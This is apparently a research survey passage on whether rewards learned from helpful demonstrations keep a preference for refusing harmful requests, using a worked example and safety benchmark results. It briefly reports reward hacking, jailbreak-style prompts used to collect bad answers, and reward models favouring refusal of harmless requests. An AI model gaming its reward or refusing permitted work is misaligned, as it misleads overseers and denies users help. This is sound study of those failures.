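A reward inferred from helpful replies could score a refusal below a dangerous answer even if the method works as intended and every demonstration is good. The argument goes like this:

1. A reward affects a model only through the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt.
2. A prompt that is missing from the demonstrations adds nothing to the objective, so the demonstrations leave the differences on that prompt open.
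3. The ranking there has to come from the reward model's starting point and from patterns it picked up on other prompts. If nearly all of those prompts called for help, the patterns may favour helping.

The first two claims are mathematical, but the last is a guess about how neural networks generalise and is the most open to disagreement.

### What the demonstrations leave open

As the first section noted, adding the same constant to every score makes no difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that the optimal policy also stays the same if the amount added, $f(x)$, depends only on the prompt. A developer could add ten points to every answer about bicycles and subtract ten from every answer about weapons without changing the optimal policy. Safety on each harmful prompt therefore depends on the refusal's score minus the dangerous answer's score.

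The maximum-likelihood objective is an average over the prompts in the dataset, and each term depends only on the scores of answers to its own prompt. If the reward is a lookup table with a separate entry for every prompt and answer, the demonstrations don't determine the scores for a prompt outside the dataset. For example, if the child's question about the pipe isn't in the dataset, swapping the entries for the refusal and the list of weapons wouldn't change the objective. Adding more demonstrations about other topics, such as bicycles, wouldn't change this.

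Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. They ask which changes to a reward would leave an expert's observed behaviour exactly the same, even with unlimited data. For two standard models of an expert who chooses somewhat randomly, the possible changes are combinations of three kinds, which carry over to language models as follows:

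- Potential shaping gives a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back on leaving. Over a whole answer this cancels, apart from an amount that depends on the prompt, so the ranking of answers stays the same.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average fixed. Writing a token has only one outcome, so there is nothing to move.
- The reward can change in any way at all on steps that the expert could never reach. A text that starts with a prompt from outside the dataset is out of reach in this sense, so the ranking of answers to that prompt can change completely.

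Only the last kind threatens safety, and it would disappear if someone knew how the expert would respond to every possible prompt. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result that, in that case, two rewards fit the same behaviour only if they differ by shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues warn that when a reward is used in an environment with very different reachable states, there are no guarantees, and the scores mostly reflect the built-in tendencies of the learning algorithm.

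Skalse and colleagues show that preference comparisons also leave the reward undetermined on steps that can't be reached, so a reward trained on preference pairs about bicycles is equally undetermined on questions about weapons. If demonstrations are at a disadvantage compared with preference pairs, the cause is the answers used in place of rejected ones, which a later part of this section covers.

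Prompts can also be lost by accident. When Sun and van der Schaar collected demonstrations for their harmlessness task, they sent 42,500 training prompts to GPT-4 but got only 25,600 responses because the service's content filter blocked the rest. The filter presumably removed many of the most openly harmful requests, where a demonstrated refusal would have been most informative.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists as a key open question when behaviour is enough to identify a reward, and how much harder identification becomes when prompts change. It suggests working out the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour, instead of a single best guess. For a harmful prompt outside the dataset, that set could include some rewards that prefer the refusal and others that prefer the dangerous answer. The developer would then at least know that the data hadn't determined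 which response the reward prefers.

### Where the ranking comes from instead

Unlike lookup tables, real reward models share weights across prompts, so training on one prompt also changes the scores on others. They usually start out as language models with tendencies of their own.

Those tendencies can last through reward training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five about relationships, such as "Love", and none about personal achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 about relationships and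 2.33 about achievement or freedom. The underlying language models had the same split in the probabilities they gave these words, even before instruction tuning. The split also appeared when Christian's team trained reward models on both families with identical preference data and settings.

The rewards in this test were trained on preference pairs and tested on one-word answers, so the result doesn't show what happens to refusals. But if a language model's leanings persist after training on tens of thousands of preference pairs, they will probably also persist on prompts that the training data doesn't address.

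Rewards derived from demonstrations differ in how they score answers to prompts the demonstrations don't cover. On a harmful prompt where fine-tuning changed nothing, a log-ratio reward gives both the refusal and the dangerous answer a score of 0, so it favors neither. But Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusing from 90% to 50%. The refusal then scores $\log(0.5/0.9) \approx -0.59$ and the dangerous answer scores $\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 1.61$, so the reward favors a side effect of fine-tuning. If the developer trains the fine-tuned model on this reward with $\beta = 1$, the probability of complying rises from 50% to 90%.

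A log-probability reward, such as the endogenous reward, ranks responses the same way as the model it comes from. If that model has already had safety training, refusals of harmful requests may well score highest even if the new demonstrations contain none. If the model has only been pre-trained, the ranking depends on what usually follows such requests in its training text.

A discriminator learns whatever cues separate the demonstrations from the contrast samples and applies them to new prompts. Suppose the policy sometimes refuses harmless questions and the demonstrator never does. A refusal is then a sign that an answer isn't a demonstration. If the dataset has no harmful prompts, nothing in it teaches the discriminator to treat refusals of harmful prompts differently. Rewards from maximum-likelihood IRL can fail in the same way because they also come from comparing demonstrations with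 the policy's answers.

### A worked example

A reward with just two adjustable numbers is enough to show this. Let $R = 1$ if an answer refuses and 0 otherwise, let $H = 1$ if the prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise, and define

$$r(x,y) = a\,R + b\,R\,H.$$

Here $a$ is the score for refusing any request, and $b$ is an extra score for refusing a harmful one. Both start at 0. An answer that doesn't refuse always scores 0, so a refusal's score is also the difference between refusing and complying.

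The demonstrator is perfect and refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one. The policy refuses 60% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. A share $p$ of the prompts is harmful. The gradient from the previous section, with $\beta = 1$, is the average for the demonstrations minus the average for the policy's answers, so one step of size 1 gives

$$a = p(1 - 0.6) + (1-p)(0 - 0.05) = 0.4p - 0.05(1-p), \qquad b = p(1 - 0.6) = 0.4p.$$

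Refusing a harmful prompt then scores $a + b = 0.85p - 0.05$, and refusing a harmless one scores $a$.

| Share of harmful prompts | Score for refusing a harmful prompt | Score for refusing a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.0500 | −0.0500 |
| 1% | −0.0415 | −0.0455 |
| 5.9% | about 0 | −0.0235 |
| 10% | +0.0350 | −0.0050 |
| 20% | +0.1200 | +0.0400 |

When 1% of prompts are harmful, the reward prefers complying with harmful requests, even though every demonstration in the dataset is correct. The policy's unnecessary refusals are rare, but they occur across the other 99% of prompts, and correcting them lowers the score of every refusal. When 20% of prompts are harmful, the reward instead prefers refusing harmless requests. It prefers the correct response to both kinds of request only when the share of harmful prompts is between about 5.9% and 11.1%.

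Those thresholds depend on the made-up numbers and aren't estimates for real datasets. For example, if the policy refused only 1% of harmless prompts, the lower threshold would drop to about 1.2%.

Longer training can make the score for refusing a harmful prompt positive, though the score may fall first. Suppose the developer re-optimises the policy after every step, with the initial policy as the reference. At $p = 1\%$, the score falls to about −0.9 after some 90 steps, and by then the policy refuses only about 38% of harmful prompts. But it also hardly ever refuses harmless ones, so the pressure against refusals fades while $b$ keeps growing. The score becomes positive after roughly 400 steps, so a developer who stopped after 100 would have a reward that still favours complying with harmful prompts.

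The correction depends on the policy changing. If all the contrast samples came from the initial policy, as they did when Li and colleagues trained an explicit reward in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, this two-number model would repeat the same step, and the score would drop by another 0.0415 each time. But a logistic discriminator trained for long enough on the same fixed samples would score refusing a harmful prompt about 0.46 above complying. A penalty on large weights, like the one Wiliński and colleagues use, would work against this, because the discriminator needs a large negative $a$ and a large positive $b$ to treat the two kinds of refusal differently.

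None of this helps when $p = 0$, because $b$ then receives no signal, however long training lasts, and a harmful request gets the same treatment as a harmless one.

### The role of contrast samples

Including harmful prompts in the dataset isn't enough to make the reward prefer refusals. In the worked example, the first step sets $b$ to $p$ times the difference between the demonstrator's refusal rate and the policy's. If the policy also refuses every harmful prompt, that difference is zero, and $b$ stays at zero even if half the dataset consists of refusals.

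A safer policy therefore makes the comparison less informative. If the policy refused 95% of harmful prompts instead of 60%, and still refused 5% of harmless ones, harmful prompts would have to make up 33% of all prompts, up from 5.9%, for the score to be positive after one step.

Wiliński and colleagues prove a matching result for PARED. Zero weights are optimal exactly when every term in the discriminator has the same average over the demonstrations as over the policy's answers. At zero weights, the gradient is half the difference between these averages, so it would give the same break-even points as the worked example.

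A reward that adds no preference against harmful answers isn't an immediate problem for a policy that already refuses harmful requests. It becomes a risk when it is used to score different answers. A developer might use it to train a less careful model or to choose the best of many samples, some of them unsafe. The policy itself might also become less safe during training. If the developer keeps refreshing the contrast samples, they will then include unsafe answers to the training prompts, and the reward can start to score those answers lower. A frozen reward can't make this correction, just as PARED's frozen discriminator couldn't correct its preference for long answers.

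When the two sides are equally safe, a discriminator probably picks up whatever other differences remain. Sun and van der Schaar considered using the fine-tuned model's answers as negative examples and the raw demonstrations as positive ones. They expected this to make reward hacking even more likely than using the initial model's answers as negatives, because the fine-tuned model is already close to the demonstrator in the qualities that matter. Differences in wording and format then make up more of the remaining gap.

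The paper's preferred version trains a classifier to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's. If both models refuse a harmful prompt, the classifier learns nothing about harm from it. If fine-tuning on helpful data has made the model refuse less often, refusals appear mostly among the initial model's answers, which serve as the negative examples, so the classifier learns to give refusals lower scores.

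Preference pairs give developers more control, because they can look for prompts that draw out an unsafe answer, as Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to do, and have someone mark that answer as worse. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies a similar idea to inferring the reward behind an already trained model. It builds failure cases into the learning objective, on the grounds that they rule out more candidate rewards than ordinary examples do. Developers working from demonstrations could also add unsafe answers as contrast samples, but they would have to do so deliberately.

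### What the error bound for the endogenous reward covers

As explained in the previous section, the preferences implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the length of the answer and $\varepsilon$ is the model's worst error in log-probability over all contexts. Fine-tuning does not directly control this worst error, because it minimises an average over the contexts in the demonstrations.

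Suppose the demonstrator would start an answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 0.1% of the time, and the fine-tuned model does so 50% of the time. The gap in log-probability is $\log 500 \approx 6.2$, and it would be infinite if the demonstrator never said "Sure". With $\alpha = 1$, the bound for a single-token answer is already 3.1, which rules out nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The actual error could also be large. If "Sure" and "Sorry" were the only possible answers, the demonstrator's true preference for "Sorry" would be 99.9%, while the endogenous reward would put it at 50%.

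A developer could therefore see very low training loss on helpful demonstrations and still have no guarantee about harmful requests. Li and colleagues don't claim such a guarantee in *Generalist Reward Models*. They say the bound applies when the model is close to the expert in log-probability, and they bound only the preferences because even full knowledge of the expert's policy wouldn't reveal the true reward.

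The bound also depends on who the expert is. If the reward comes from a raw pre-trained model, the "expert" is everyone who wrote the training text. A perfect fit, with $\varepsilon = 0$, would recover the preferences implied by their writing. Many of them wrote willingly about weapons, so the reward might not prefer refusing a request for weapons information to answering it.

Extracting a second reward from the improved model doesn't help either, because it adds no new information about harm. Li and colleagues show that a policy trained to the optimum on its endogenous reward is already optimal for the next reward extracted from it, so the process stops after one round.

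### Why implicit rewards often generalise worse

Whether a reward prefers a refusal on harmful prompts missing from the data depends largely on how it generalises, which varies with how it computes its score. An explicit reward model computes the score from a language model's hidden representation, the list of numbers that encodes the text so far. An implicit reward, such as a log-ratio reward or the implicit version of maximum-likelihood IRL, computes it from the language model's probabilities.

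Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the two types using the same language models, preference pairs and loss. (Razin also led the work on reward accuracy that the first section described.) Their mathematical analysis keeps the hidden representations fixed and asks how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other answer. For an explicit reward the change is proportional to

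$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle,$$

where each $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt with an answer. The new answer's score rises if its representation lines up better with the chosen answer than with the rejected one. Since these representations tend to encode meaning, the lesson can carry over to answers that share no words with the training examples.

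For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Raising the score of one answer can lower the score of another that means the same thing in different words. In a simplified setting with one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that training doesn't change the difference in score between two tokens that never appeared in the training data. The implicit reward's accuracy on such pairs therefore stays at 50%, while an explicit reward can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised.

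One experiment used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Four answers that agreed were marked as chosen, and four that disagreed were marked as rejected. Explicit and implicit rewards both learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the same answers, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, meaning they almost always ranked the answers that disagreed higher.

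The difference was smaller in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues trained rewards on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On new examples from the same dataset, the explicit rewards were right 75.2% of the time and the implicit ones 64.6%. When the answers were paraphrases or translations, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%. On mathematics and code, though, the implicit rewards were right more often (72.0% against 62.1%).

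Refusals can be worded in many ways, so the paraphrase results are a concern for a dataset with only a few refusals. An implicit reward might score "I can't help with that" highly but fail to raise the score of "That's not something I'm willing to explain", or even lower it. The evidence is less clear when harmful requests are an entirely new topic. The closest comparison is the tests on mathematics and code, where the implicit rewards did better. All of these rewards were learned from preference pairs, and none of the tests involved safety.

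Good generalisation isn't necessarily safe, either. Suppose the demonstrations are helpful replies and the contrast samples are vaguer or less complete. An explicit reward might correctly capture the fact that a good answer does what the user asked, and then apply this to the question about the pipe. An implicit reward that had only memorised phrases from answers about bicycles might do less damage.

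### The best reply: the model may already represent harm

Pre-training data includes a lot of text about danger, crime and cruelty, and about how decent people respond to them. A reward model built on a pre-trained model therefore doesn't have to learn what harm is from a few refusals. It only has to learn to connect something it already represents to the score. On this view, the demonstrations still leave the ranking open, but the reward model won't usually get it wrong.

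The worked example can show how much difference this might make. It gave the two features, refusing in general and refusing something harmful, equal strength. Suppose that the language model represents the harmful case $k$ times as strongly, so that the reward is $a\,R + b\,k\,R\,H$. The stronger feature gets a gradient $k$ times as large, and the result then counts $k$ times as much in the score, so the effect grows with $k^2$. After one step, refusing a harmful prompt scores

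$$0.4p\,(1 + k^2) - 0.05(1-p).$$

The break-even share falls from 5.9% to about 1.2% with $k = 3$, and to about 0.12%, or roughly one prompt in 800, with $k = 10$. If the model's internal representation distinguishes harm clearly enough, a few refusals could have the same effect as hundreds would otherwise.

Some evidence suggests that harm does stand out. Cao and colleagues' probe could still identify harmful requests after fine-tuning. On the safety part of RM-Bench, the endogenous reward that Li and colleagues took from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better answer 91.2% of the time without any reward training. Four reward models that other developers had trained scored between 85.4% and 95.7%. The endogenous reward did much worse on mathematics and code, where it scored 56.7% and 53.2%.

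However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through preference training, so the 91.2% may mostly reflect safety preferences it learned then. A bias towards short answers may also help it rank refusals higher, because refusals are often short. A fairer test would use a model that has only had pre-training, or one fine-tuned only on helpful demonstrations.

A model can also represent harm without preferring to avoid it, as many did in Cao and colleagues' experiments when they complied anyway. In the worked example, a larger $k$ reduces the amount of evidence needed, but with no harmful prompts, $b$ stays at zero whatever the value of $k$. A real reward model has many more than two features, and some might carry over from ordinary demonstrations. Replies that are careful about medication doses or considerate towards other people might raise the score of a careful answer to a dangerous question.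 But these replies also do what the user asked, and that feature would raise the score of the dangerous answer.

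## How do benchmarks test whether a reward prefers the safe answer?

Several public benchmarks for reward models include tests of whether a reward prefers the safe answer. Most of the reward models they rank were trained on preference pairs, so the results below show what the tests can detect and how reward models fail them, but don't establish how rewards inferred from demonstrations behave.

### RewardBench and its safety subsets

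*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Later, harder benchmarks mostly follow its design. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as correct if the chosen answer scores higher, so guessing gets 50%. The four categories are Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and answers that are subtly off topic), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code).

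Safety has 740 prompts in five subsets:

- Refusals Dangerous and Refusals Offensive have 100 prompts each. The chosen answers are refusals by GPT-3.5, and the rejected ones are harmful answers by Dolphin, an uncensored open model.
- XSTest Should Refuse has 154 harmful prompts from XSTest, a test set for excessive caution. The chosen answer refuses, at least in part, and the rejected one complies.
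- XSTest Should Respond has 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Here the chosen answer complies and the rejected one refuses.
- Do-Not-Answer has 136 questions that a responsible model shouldn't answer. The chosen answer is harmless and the rejected one is harmful.

A reward that ignores the prompt and always scores compliance above refusal gets only the 250 Should Respond prompts right, for a score of 250/740, or about 34%. A reward that always prefers refusal gets the other 490 right, or about 66%, if the harmless answers in Do-Not-Answer count as refusals. Neither reward can tell a harmful request from a harmless one, but readers could easily mistake a Safety score of 66% for moderate competence.

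The published averages favour refusal even more, apparently because they swap the sizes of the two XSTest subsets, Should Refuse and Should Respond. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which led the ranking, scored 100% on Should Refuse and 87.2% on Should Respond. Its five subset scores average 90.5% when weighted by the stated sizes, but the published average is 92.2%, which matches the swapped sizes. The same swap reproduces the published average of every reward in the table below. The stated sizes seem to be correct, since the scores on Should Respond are all multiples of 1/250. With the swapped sizes, always complying would score about 21% and always refusing about 79%.

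### How preference-trained rewards fail

Lambert and colleagues noticed three types of reward. Some handle both kinds of prompt well, some nearly always favour compliance, and some favour refusal even when the request is harmless. The table shows examples of each, with accuracy in per cent.

| Reward | Dangerous | Offensive | Should Refuse | Do-Not-Answer | Should Respond | Published Safety average |
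|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 79.4 | 87.2 | 92.2 |
| Beaver cost | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 76.5 | 35.2 | 81.8 |
| Zephyr-7B alpha | 48.0 | 58.0 | 79.2 | 71.3 | 96.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 76.0 | 91.0 | 87.0 | 58.1 | 16.8 | 66.1 |
| Zephyr-7B beta | 30.0 | 32.0 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 97.6 | 61.0 |
| UltraRM-13B | 30.0 | 28.0 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 94.4 | 56.0 |
| PairRM | 9.0 | 1.0 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 95.2 | 40.1 |
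| Beaver reward | 3.0 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 19.1 | 78.8 | 29.4 |

Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat scores 66.1%, which looks respectable, but it prefers a refusal for five out of six harmless prompts. PairRM makes the opposite mistake, preferring the offensive answer for 99 of 100 prompts, which is far worse than guessing. If a developer used PairRM for best-of-N selection, it might well pick an offensive answer when the candidates included one.

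A single project trained both Beaver models, one to score helpfulness (the "reward") and the other to score harm (the "cost"). The helpfulness model ranked the refusal higher for 3 of the 100 dangerous prompts, and the harm model did so for 99. On Chat, the helpfulness model scored 81.8% and the harm model 61.7%. So a reward trained only on judgements of helpfulness can rank ordinary answers fairly well and still get nearly every dangerous prompt wrong.

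The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Beaver cost scores almost 26 points higher than UltraRM on the published average, but if harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, UltraRM would be ahead, with about 68% against 64%. Detecting a lost safety preference therefore requires the subset scores, because the total can mislead.

The two Zephyr models, alpha and beta, are the closest thing in RewardBench to an experiment on coverage. Lambert and colleagues say the models differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, and they link alpha's higher Safety score to the removal of refusals from the dataset, presumably beta's. On the 490 prompts that call for a safe answer, alpha was right 66% of the time and beta 49%. Beta did slightly better on Should Respond and scored 95.3% on Chat, compared with alpha's 91.6%. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes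 from only one pair of models, which learned from preference pairs rather than demonstrations.

The scoring formula also affects how strongly a reward prefers the safe answer. Lambert and colleagues normally scored DPO-trained models, such as Zephyr, by the log-ratio between the trained model and its reference model. When they used the trained model's log-probability alone, Safety scores fell for all 14 models they tested, by between 9.8 and 48.7 points, and for 13 of them Safety fell more than Chat. An endogenous reward also omits the reference model, so it could rank refusals quite differently from a log-ratio reward, even if both came from the same fine-tuned model.

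### How an overall average hides a safety loss

The overall RewardBench score combines the four categories with a set of older preference tests, which count half:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{older tests}}{4.5}.$$

Safety makes up about 22% of the overall score. If a reward went from getting all 100 dangerous prompts right to getting them all wrong, its Safety score would fall by 13.5 points, but its overall score would fall by only 3, which a small improvement in coding could offset.

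Models with similar overall scores in the rankings can differ widely in how often they prefer refusals to dangerous prompts. Zephyr-7B beta scores 71.8 overall, just above Starling-RM-7B at 71.4, but Starling prefers the refusal for 87% of the dangerous prompts and Zephyr for only 30%. Zephyr makes up the difference in Reasoning, where it scores 77.9 against 58.0, and in Chat Hard.

### RM-Bench and the problem of style

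Because refusals are often short, a reward's bias towards long or short answers can distort these tests. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate style from substance in *RM-Bench* by preparing every answer in three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Each version of the better answer is compared with each version of the worse one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the easy comparisons the better answer has the richer style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the worse answer has the richer style.

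Style strongly affected accuracy. Across all categories, the top reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones.

The safety part has 284 prompts that a model should refuse and 157 that it should answer. A reward that always preferred refusal would score about 64% if all the prompts are pooled, or 50% if the scores for the two groups are averaged. The top 20 rewards scored between 78.9% and 95.7% on safety, but none scored above 71.4% on mathematics or 59.4% on code. Liu and colleagues also examined a reward that scores correctness separately. This score clearly separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones only in the safety domain. They take this as a sign that reward models detect harmful content better than subtle errors.

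On the prompts that a model should refuse, a reward could also get some comparisons right by recognising GPT-4o's prose, since GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers. GPT-4o also produced the shorter versions of both answers, which should weaken this cue. The dangerous and offensive subsets of RewardBench have the same problem, since GPT-3.5 wrote one answer in each pair and Dolphin wrote the other. If a GPT model wrote the demonstrations, a discriminator that had learned to recognise its style might score well on these tests without any preference for safety.

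### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by pairing each chosen answer with three rejected ones. The reward has to score the chosen answer above all three, so guessing gets only 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and leading rewards score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues based the 450 prompts in its safety domain on CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with. In one example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. One answer declines and the other three give instructions. Where appropriate, the answer that declines can be a partial refusal. The prompts leave out categories where people disagree about what a model should do. Most recent models correctly declined the remaining requests, so Malik and colleagues had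 to use models with weak safety training and instructions designed to get round refusals to collect enough bad answers.

Because every prompt has one refusal and three compliant answers, a reward that always preferred refusal would score 100%, and one that always preferred compliance would score 0%. The domain therefore clearly tests whether a reward has lost its preference for refusal, but it can't detect over-refusal, so a reward like Beaver cost might score near the top.

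The 21 leading models in Malik and colleagues' ranking scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on safety, so the best preference-trained rewards now nearly always prefer the refusal on prompts like these. A demonstration-derived reward that scored 60% would fall far below this range. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader, scored 96.7% on safety and 66.3% on following precise instructions. Researchers were still using the benchmark in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judge models on five of its six domains.

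A benchmark's overall score can hide a drop in safety. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one pass through a preference dataset, and another for two passes. The second model's safety score was lower, at 78.4 compared with 88.0, but gains in other domains offset this, and its overall score was slightly higher, at 63.7 compared with 63.4.

Both the training data and the starting model affect the safety score. With the same starting model, the score was 81.1% after training on one preference dataset and 88.0% after training on another. With both datasets combined, a reward built on Llama 8B after pre-training alone scored 82.7%, and one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 89.6%.

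### RMGAP: a safety score without harmful requests

A category called "Safety" doesn't always test for harm avoidance. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether rewards can adapt to what different users want. For each task, Zhou and Li generated four answers in different styles, then wrote prompts that each suit only one answer. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another requests an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop.

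To get a variety of styles, Zhou and Li used only XSTest's harmless prompts and the FalseReject dataset, and filtered out answers that contained standard refusal phrases. That makes sense for their purpose, but a reward could always prefer compliance without losing points. The most accurate reward in pairwise comparisons, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 73.2% on this Safety domain and an endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.9%, but neither score is evidence for or against a loss of safety preferences.

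### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward gave 4.48 to a correct description of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to an incorrect one, which counts as a full success. But a reward that ranks answers correctly by small margins may hardly change a policy. If a reference policy refuses a harmful request 10% of the time and $\beta = 1$, scoring the refusal 0.1 points higher than compliance raises the optimal refusal rate to only about 11%, while scoring it 5 points higher raises the rate to about 94%. RewardBench 2 takes gap size into account only in its Ties domain, which tests questions with several correct answers.

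Best-of-N selection is also harder than a pairwise test, because the right answer must outrank every alternative. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was right in 70.0% of RMGAP's pairwise comparisons, but it ranked the right answer above all three alternatives only 49.2% of the time. Similarly, if a reward preferred a refusal to any given unsafe answer with 95% probability, and its mistakes were independent, it would rank the refusal above 15 unsafe answers only 46% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because every comparison involves the same refusal and so mistakes tend to occur together.

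A benchmark score is only a rough guide to what a policy will do after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance in best-of-16 selection, but their tasks included mathematics, coding and factual questions, and none tested harmful requests.

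Their reinforcement learning experiments were less encouraging. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tasks. Training with any of nine rewards that scored about 50 to 69 on the benchmark raised that average to roughly 60. Three rewards with higher benchmark scores, from 69 to 73, raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, probably because they were built on a model trained differently from the policy. Liu and colleagues did include safety tasks when they compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of trained policies. They found a moderate correlation of 0.55 across mathematics, code and safety together, but they tested only four rewards, so it could have been chance ($p = 0.07$).

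Finally, these benchmarks mostly treat refusing as the safe choice. They don't compare a curt refusal with one that offers good alternatives, or a full refusal with an answer that leaves out only the dangerous part. Do-Not-Answer is the closest to an exception, since it requires only that the chosen answer be harmless. Some otherwise strong rewards do worse on it. Starling-RM-34B, for example, was right on 97.4% of Should Refuse prompts but only 61.8% of Do-Not-Answer prompts, possibly because it scores refusals more reliably than other safe answers. A reward could therefore pass most of these tests and still score a good reply about self-harm too low, because such a reply is often not a refusal.

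## What happens to safety in rewards that were inferred from demonstrations?

Few researchers have published a Safety score for a reward inferred from demonstrations, and the fullest set of numbers comes from a reward that also learned from preference pairs. When a reward scored safe answers clearly higher than unsafe ones, either the demonstrations showed harm avoidance or the language model behind the reward had already had safety training. We therefore can't learn from these cases what happens when harm avoidance is missing.

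### Adding demonstrations to preference pairs

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, train one reward on both kinds of data. They call the method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It maximises

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

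where $\mathcal{D}$ holds the demonstrations, $\mathcal{P}$ holds the preference pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is the optimal policy for the reward $r_\theta$ under the usual KL penalty. The first term is maximum-likelihood IRL and the second is the Bradley–Terry objective. The weight $w_1$ sets how much the demonstrations count. At $w_1 = 0$, AIHF becomes ordinary reward training on preference pairs.

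Their largest experiment used 208,000 UltraChat conversations as demonstrations and 61,100 UltraFeedback comparisons as preference pairs. The reward model started as a copy of Mistral-7B that other developers had fine-tuned on UltraChat. In practice, according to Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, the base model answered the UltraChat prompts, and each answer became the loser in a pair against the demonstration. They then trained the reward model on these pairs together with UltraFeedback's. If the team used both datasets in full, demonstrations supplied about 77% of the pairs.

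Neither dataset was designed to teach harm avoidance. OpenAI's Turbo models generated the UltraChat dialogues for training in instruction-following, though they may have declined some requests. GPT-4 labelled the responses in UltraFeedback on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty.

Li and colleagues scored the AIHF reward on RewardBench, next to two rewards that learned from UltraFeedback alone. One was a standard Bradley–Terry reward, and the other was the log-ratio reward of a model trained with DPO. The table gives accuracy in per cent. (The DPO reward's Chat score is the value that its published average implies.)

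| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about 37.4 | 55.92 | 64.14 | 47.33 | 51.21 |
| Bradley–Terry | 95.11 | 56.58 | 63.69 | 69.22 | 71.15 |
| AIHF | 94.41 | 55.37 | 63.98 | 76.75 | 72.63 |

AIHF scored 7.5 points higher than the Bradley–Terry reward on Reasoning, the improvement highlighted in the paper's text. Its Safety score was 0.29 points higher, a difference of about two of the test's 740 prompts, which is far too few to count as a change.

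The DPO reward is a poor baseline. Its Chat score of 37% is worse than guessing, while Zephyr-7B beta, also trained from the same Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback, scored 95.3% in the original RewardBench results. Something probably went wrong in the DPO reward's training or scoring.

All three Safety scores are low. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) lists scores between 91.5% and 92.8% for four strong reward models, including Skywork-8B and Nemotron-340B. A reward that always preferred refusal would score about 79% under RewardBench's published weights. If Li and colleagues used those weights, the AIHF reward was right on between 55% and 81% of the prompts that call for a safe answer, depending on how well it did on the harmless ones. Zephyr-7B beta would have been near the bottom of such a range because it almost always favoured compliance.

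### Is this evidence against the hypothesis?

Adding a large set of demonstrations that were mostly about following instructions changed the reward's Reasoning score but didn't measurably lower its Safety score. This is weak evidence against the idea that rewards inferred from helpfulness demonstrations lose safety preferences.

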